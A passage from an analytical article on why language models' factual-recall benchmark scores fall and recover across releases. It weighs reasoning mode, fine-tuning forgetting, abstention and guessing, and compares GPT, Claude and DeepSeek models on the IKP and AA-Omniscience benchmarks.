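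GPT-5.4 shows why a new base doesn't prove that retraining caused a lower score. GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version, scored 77.8%, above GPT-5 itself. The two 5.4 models gave the same wrong answer on 7 of 69 questions, just enough to put them in Li's "related" group. If they share a base, it probably holds many of the facts that GPT-5.4 missed. GPT-5.4 would then have a retrieval problem, which retraining on different data would not explain. However, part of the Pro model's advantage comes from guessing, since it abstained on only about 5% of the questions in the three hardest tiers.

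### Reasoning mode can create or hide a drop

Li tested 30 models with and without thinking. Thinking raised the IKP score of 18 of them, and the average change across all 30 was +2.3 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most (17.3 points), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the most (11.0 points).

The effect is uneven across models. The median change is less than 1 point, and most of the average change comes from a few models that decline many questions when they answer directly. The table shows fifth-tier results for three models, with the result without thinking listed first.

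| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34% → 84% | 2% → 12% | 64% → 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 25% → 71% | 1% → 6% | 74% → 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% → 48% | 8% → 2% | 15% → 50% |

V4 Pro attempted another 60% of the questions when it was thinking, and about five-sixths of those extra answers were right. Since reasoning can't supply an arbitrary fact, the model must have already stored most of these facts. Thinking may have helped it retrieve them, made it more willing to answer, or both. But thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet decline many questions it could answer.

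The tier scores in the study's appendix show that thinking added an average of about 3 points in the third tier, 5 in the fourth and 6 in the fifth across the 30 pairs. Li writes that the benefit peaks in the third and fourth tiers, but these averages suggest otherwise. The choice of mode therefore matters most for the fairly obscure questions on which generations of models tend to differ.

An evaluator who tests the predecessor in one mode and the successor in the other could mistake the effect of thinking for a change in knowledge. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 65.9% without thinking, and V4 Pro scored 77.3% with it, an apparent gain of 11.4 points. Comparing V3.2 with thinking to V4 Pro without it gives an apparent drop of 8.9 points.

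Even matched modes can give different answers, so it's best to run both.

| Older → newer model | Both without thinking (points) | Both with thinking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Sonnet 4 | −21.5 | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 4.7 | −5.9 | −5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 → V4 Pro | −5.8 | +8.3 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scores lower than its predecessor without thinking but higher with it, so it almost certainly didn't lose a large share of the older model's facts. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is nearly the same with or without thinking, so the reasoning mode doesn't explain it. Caution could still explain it, because Opus 4.7 abstained more than Opus 4.6 in both modes.

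Some predecessors, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, have no thinking mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.2 points below Gemini 2.0 Flash with thinking turned off and 3.9 points above it with thinking turned on. Someone choosing between the two products may reasonably prefer the comparison with thinking on, but the one with thinking off is the fairer test of what the models can recall directly.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

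A model can also lose facts after pretraining. Fine-tuning it on new information changes its weights, which may damage the knowledge already stored in them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in three small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

They first sorted questions about entities into those a model always answered correctly and those it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 questions of each kind, so that it practised answering and also learned 8,000 new facts, and tested it on facts it had known beforehand that were not in the fine-tuning data. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

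| Fine-tuning method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, standard training | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Same data, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Same data, with self-distillation | within 1.5 points of standard training | about 91% |

Accuracy on the other known facts reached 93% early in standard training, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the data contained only known facts, so learning new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself.

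Changing only the attention layers, which pass information between words, was enough for the model to learn the question format. This prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned almost none of the new facts.

Self-distillation allowed it to do both. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a frozen copy, and then continued with the full data while penalising the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities:

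loss = loss on the training answers + λ × KL divergence from the frozen copy

With λ set to 1, accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak. The teacher is the model's own earlier version, so the method protects existing knowledge and doesn't bring in facts from a larger model.

New facts seem to interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way, so a model with plenty of spare capacity could still forget. In the next experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented facts about entities with either realistic names or random codes. Forgetting grew sharply as they added facts about entities with realistic names, but there was almost none with codes, even after a million new facts. A model that learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. If the models had forgotten because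 they ran out of room, the facts about entities with codes should have pushed out old ones too.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard training and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. With standard training, it ended only 2.6 points below where it started. That 2.6-point drop is probably a better guide to ordinary post-training than the 15-point loss, which came from a dataset deliberately made up of half new facts. Nobody outside the large labs knows how much their models forget or which safeguards they use.

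A second study, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026), seems at first to contradict this. It trained four small assistant models on new documents, either synthetic news stories or biomedical texts, and the models mainly lost skills gained in post-training. On the news stories, instruction-following scores fell by about 8 to 15 points, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro barely changed.

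The two results are compatible. Multiple-choice tests measure recognition, which survived further training better than recall did in Davidson and colleagues' experiments. A successor could therefore match its predecessor on MMLU-Pro but have lost the ability to answer some of the same questions without the answer choices.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the more a skill had improved in post-training, the more it fell afterwards, with a correlation of about 0.9. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its base version. Models also learn to abstain largely in post-training, so a model updated with new documents might start guessing again. The study didn't test this, but a successor that gave more wrong answers and followed instructions less well would be consistent with it.

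If forgetting caused a drop in score, the two models should share a base, most of the lost correct answers should become wrong ones, and the losses should cluster around subjects close to the new training data. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 share a base, but V3.1 abstained on most of the questions that only V3 had answered correctly. Forgetting could explain that drop only if V3.1 had also learned to decline questions it could no longer answer.

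### Matching a drop to its cause

Weight compression is harder to detect from outside. Li cites work by Cai and colleagues in which statistical tests on a model's text failed to detect compression reliably. With a closed model, the best available check is to repeat the recall test on different dates or through different providers and look for unexplained changes.

A single drop can have several causes, as may have happened in the GPT-5 line. For each cause, the table lists the sign that best distinguishes it from the others and the most useful test for it.

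| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring or question set | The result changes with the penalty or the benchmark | Rescore the same responses, then try a second benchmark |
| Greater caution | Abstentions replace correct answers, and wrong answers fall by a larger proportion | Force guesses on the declined questions |
| Smaller model | The model misses rare facts of every kind, even when it guesses | Check published parameter counts, then try forced guesses and multiple choice |
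| Distillation | The model attempts more than it knows and repeats another model's errors | Train a model of the same size without a teacher, which usually only the developer can do |
| New base or data mix | The successor gains many facts as well as losing many, and may have a later cutoff | Compare answers question by question, then check for shared wrong answers |
| Reasoning mode | The drop shrinks or reverses when both models think | Run both models in both modes |
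| Forgetting in fine-tuning | The models share a base, and wrong answers replace correct ones near newly taught subjects | Test copies saved before and after fine-tuning |
| Compressed weights | The same model scores differently between providers or dates | Run the original and compressed weights on the same questions |

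## How later releases recovered and how to judge a recovery

Several model families recovered after their IKP scores dropped. Li names the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 releases as examples. But a higher score can come from more stored facts, better retrieval of facts the model already had (usually by reasoning first), or more guessing. Only storing more facts can make up for facts the model no longer stores, and more guessing can raise accuracy while making the model less reliable.

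### Two tests of recovery

The model to compare with is the one before the drop, not the low point. A later model has fully recovered if it passes two tests:

1. When an evaluator tells both models to guess, the later one gets more questions right.
2. When both are free to abstain, the later one gives no more wrong answers.

Suppose the model before the drop gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. A later model gets 62 right and 36 wrong, and declines 2. Its accuracy is higher, but if the older model gets 66 right when it has to answer every question, the later model has not recovered on either test. It would get at most 64 right under the same rule, and it gives 26 more wrong answers when both models are free to decline.

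Epoch AI's current SimpleQA Verified runs suit the first test well because every model gets the same instruction to guess. The logs show each answer and its grade, so readers can compare two models question by question. But the filtering against Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes it easier for later Claude models to appear to have recovered, and Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct saw the questions in training.

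IKP lets models abstain, so its results give only a range for what a model would score if it had to answer every question. The model should get at least its current share of correct answers, C. It should get at most about C / (C + W), where W is its share of wrong answers, because it is unlikely to do better on the questions it declined than on those it answered. On IKP's sixth tier, GPT-5 got 44% right and 26% wrong, so it should score between 44% and 63% with no abstentions. A later model that scores above that range has very probably passed the first test.

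### Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek

The table gives overall IKP scores without thinking, and the average breakdown for the three hardest tiers, calculated from the paper's appendix. Abstentions are the remainder, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Overall | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (before the drop) | 72.6% | 42% | 16% | 42% |
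| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 6% | 3% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.8% | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3 (before the drop) | 68.8% | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 58.9% | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.9% | 28% | 23% | 49% |

Sonnet 4.6 regained almost 19 of the 21.5 points that Sonnet 4 had lost. But it attempted more of the hard questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got fewer right and gave nearly twice as many wrong answers, so it fails the second test. It probably fails the first too, at least on the sixth tier, where its ceiling is about 36% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37% without having to guess. Sonnet 5 is more careful than Sonnet 4.6, but it still gives fewer correct answers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and slightly more wrong ones.

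I would not treat this as settled, because it depends on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unusually high score without thinking. When both models think, Sonnet 4.6 is 8.4 points ahead, though it gives about six times as many wrong answers in the hardest tiers (28% against 5%). In the first version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer far more often. If that run was more typical, Sonnet 4.6 has overtaken it comfortably.

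Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.2 points above Sonnet 4.5 without thinking but only 3.8 points above it with thinking. Sonnet 4.5 could apparently already recall many of the extra facts with thinking, so most of the improvement doesn't look like new knowledge.

The Haiku models have not recovered in these results. Haiku 4.5 belongs to the generation in which Li reports a recovery, but it scored below 3.5 Haiku. Li tested no later Haiku model.

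DeepSeek V3.2 regained 7 of the 9.9 points that V3.1 had lost. It gave fewer wrong answers than V3, so it passes the second test, but the limits are too wide to tell whether it passes the first. With thinking on, V3.2 scored 69.0%. In the hardest tiers, it answered 33% of questions correctly and 34% incorrectly, and abstained on 33%, almost the same split as V3.

V3.2 has the same number of parameters as V3 and seems to share a base with V3.1, since it repeated V3.1's wrong answers about a third of the time. Because the obscure facts came back in such a similar model, V3.1 probably never lost most of them. DeepSeek could have retaught them in further training, but a change in how readily the model answers is a simpler explanation for both the drop and the recovery.

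### Claude Opus and Fable

Li tested no Opus model older than Opus 4, so we can't measure a recovery against an earlier Opus and can only follow the scores upwards from Opus 4. The table includes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells above the Opus models at twice the token price of Opus 4.8. The last two columns are averages for the three hardest tiers, without thinking.

| Model | Overall | Overall with thinking | Correct | Wrong |
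|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 51.1% | 61.1% | 7% | 4% |
| Opus 4.1 | 56.1% | 70.7% | 13% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 70.6% | 38% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 75.1% | 40% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 69.8% | 29% | 10% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | not listed | 20% | 7% |
| Fable 5 | 80.5% | not listed | 57% | 13% |

With thinking off, Opus 4.5 scores 15 points higher than Opus 4.1, but the gap disappears with thinking on. Opus 4.5 may now give immediately the answers that Opus 4.1 gave only after reasoning. This helps anyone who uses the model with thinking off, but the higher score is poor evidence that Opus 4.5 stores more facts.

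By Opus 4.8, just over half of the gain since Opus 4 had disappeared. Wrong answers fell too, and the results look different under a scoring rule that penalises them. On the original AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis gave Opus 4.6 an index of 14 in March 2026 and Opus 4.7 an index of 26 in results from that spring.

The evidence for a gain in knowledge is strongest for Fable 5. It gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Opus 4.6, the best of the Opus models on IKP. On the sixth tier it scored 60%, above the 53% ceiling for Opus 4.6, so it very probably passes both tests. On the fifth tier both models score too close to the maximum to show which knows more. But Fable 5 is a different and more expensive product, so a customer who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 doesn't benefit from its improvement.

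### How guessing and knowledge mix in GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on IKP, compared with 75.8% for GPT-5, the last model before OpenAI's scores dropped. In the three hardest tiers, GPT-5.5 answered 61% of questions correctly and 36% incorrectly, and abstained on only 4%. GPT-5 answered 47% correctly and 21% incorrectly. GPT-5.5 therefore fails the second test, and some of its extra correct answers must come from attempting more questions.

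Guessing can't explain all of the gain. GPT-5.5 scored 67% on the sixth tier, slightly above GPT-5's ceiling of 63%. A comparison with GPT-5.4 Pro is more convincing because both models attempted nearly all of the hardest questions, much as they would in a forced-guess test. GPT-5.5 answered 61% of them correctly, compared with 51% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and its share of wrong answers was 9 points lower. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gain either, since GPT-5.5's overall score was the same with thinking on or off. OpenAI probably gave the model more facts or made it better at recalling them directly.

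AA-Omniscience gives a less clear result. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports 57% accuracy, the highest of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is consistent with the index of 20 that Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5. The index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so about 37% of the model's responses were wrong. This is 86% of the 43% of questions it didn't get right, and about 39% of the questions it attempted.

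Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.5 (55%) but gave far fewer wrong answers (22%). To match GPT-5.5's accuracy, it would have needed to answer about another 16% of the questions and get one in ten of those right. GPT-5.5's lead in accuracy on this test is therefore almost no evidence that it knew more. The 15-point gap in wrong answers is much better evidence that GPT-5.5 was more willing to guess.

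### The standings in December 2026

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the index. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on v1.1, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67.

The next table shows how the leading scores changed. The shares of wrong answers, the accuracy of Opus 4.7, and the hallucination rates of Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 were calculated from the published figures.

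| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index or net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | v1 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | v1 | 61% | 24% | 62% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

In Artificial Analysis' August results, Opus 5's share of correct answers was about 15 points higher than Opus 4.7's, and its share of wrong answers was about 4 points higher. It answered more questions, and roughly four in five of the additional answers were right.

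The gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 looks much more like the result of guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 1 September that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Correct and wrong answers each increased by 1.8 percentage points, so the index didn't move. A model with the same knowledge could produce this result by answering more of the questions on which it had an even chance of being right.

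Fable 5.2 is harder to compare with Fable 5.1 because the table gives Fable 5.1's score on v1 of the question set and Fable 5.2's on v1.1. Artificial Analysis charts models' net scores on both versions together, which is useful for finding the exact change. Even without that chart, it is fairly clear that Fable 5.2 improved. Version 1.1 dropped questions that most models answered correctly, which almost certainly lowers Fable 5.1's accuracy, so Fable 5.2's lead on the same questions should be more than 12 points. Fable 5.1 had already attempted 93.4% of the questions on v1, so more guessing could explain little of a gain that size. Fable 5.2 must have stored more of the answers or become better at retrieving them.

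Google's Gemini 4 models improved in a different way, with hallucination rates of about 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon (at its medium setting) and Gemini 4 Argon (at high). The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro at its launch, and the rate later fell to 50% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those earlier rates are from v1, but the change of questions matters less here. Removing questions that a model gets right changes neither its number of wrong answers nor the number of questions it fails to get right, so its hallucination rate stays the same.

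A 4% hallucination rate doesn't show how much a model knows. The next lowest rate on v1.1, 8%, is from a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B. The third-highest net score was 64, so neither of the two Gemini 4 models scored above that. With so few wrong answers, their accuracy was at most about 66%, at least 13 points below Fable 5.2. They must also have left about a third of the questions unanswered or only partially answered.

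OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can be compared with GPT-5.5 on the original version of the benchmark. According to Artificial Analysis, it led that version in September with an index of 44 but was not among the three highest for accuracy, so it got at most about 65% right. Its share of wrong answers was therefore at most about 21%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5, which easily passes the second test. Whether it passes the first is unclear, because the index alone doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra gave more correct answers.

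Published scores for the newer Claude models also shifted between dates. At Fable 5's launch in June, its index was 40 and its hallucination rate was 55%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. These figures imply an accuracy of about 61%, but the figure published by September was 65.4%. Opus 5's hallucination rate shifted similarly, from 50% in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* to about 62% implied by the August figures. Comparing Fable 5's launch score with Fable 5.1's September score would show a gain of 6 points, although the gain between their September scores was less than 2.

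Some scores also combine answers from two models. Anthropic routes questions that trigger Fable 5's safeguards to Opus 4.8, and this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions at launch. If Opus 4.8 has weaker factual recall, the combined score understates Fable 5's recall.

### Which causes are documented

Opus 4.1 is the best-documented case. Li cites Anthropic's description of it as a post-training update to Opus 4, and the two models' shared wrong answers fit that description. Opus 4.1's score with thinking still rose by 9.6 points, so a developer can recover almost 10 points without training a new base model.

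DeepSeek V3.2's documented parameter count is unchanged from its predecessor's, so a larger model can't explain its recovery. The idea that DeepSeek made it less cautious is an inference from its answers. The same is true of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5, whose sizes and training data Anthropic has not disclosed.

The claims about larger models are weaker. Li reads GPT-5.5's score as a sign of "a genuine scale-up". Artificial Analysis (2026) suggested at Fable 5's launch that it could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models, because accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises with size among open models. Both suggestions are plausible, and Fable 5's higher price fits the second. But both infer size from the recall score, so using size to explain that score would be circular. Better training data could also have raised the score.
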